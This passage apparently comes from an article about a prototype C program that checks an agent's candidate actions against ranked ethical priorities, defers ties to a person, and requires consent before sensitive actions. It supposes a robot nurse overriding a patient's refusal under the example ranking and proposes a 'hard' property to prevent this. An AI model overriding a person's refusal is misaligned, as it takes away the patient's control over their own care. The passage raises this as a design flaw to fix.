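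The checker compares actions one priority level at a time, much as Ethan does. If two actions tie at every level, it reports that the rules do not decide between them, so that a person can choose or add a rule. Properties can also cover sequences of events, and one suggested property is that consent must precede a sensitive action.

So far this exists as a short C program with a handful of invented cases. The researchers entered details by hand, such as whether telling an attacker the truth about someone's location would endanger a life. They have not trained a model this way, so there is no evidence yet that it would make an agent more likely to ask.

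The example priorities rank avoiding serious harm (90) above respect for autonomy (70), so a robot nurse that used them could override a refusal, as it could under a policy like Ethan's. To prevent this, a designer could declare respect for refusals a "hard" property. The robot could then override a refusal only if every available action violated at least one hard property.
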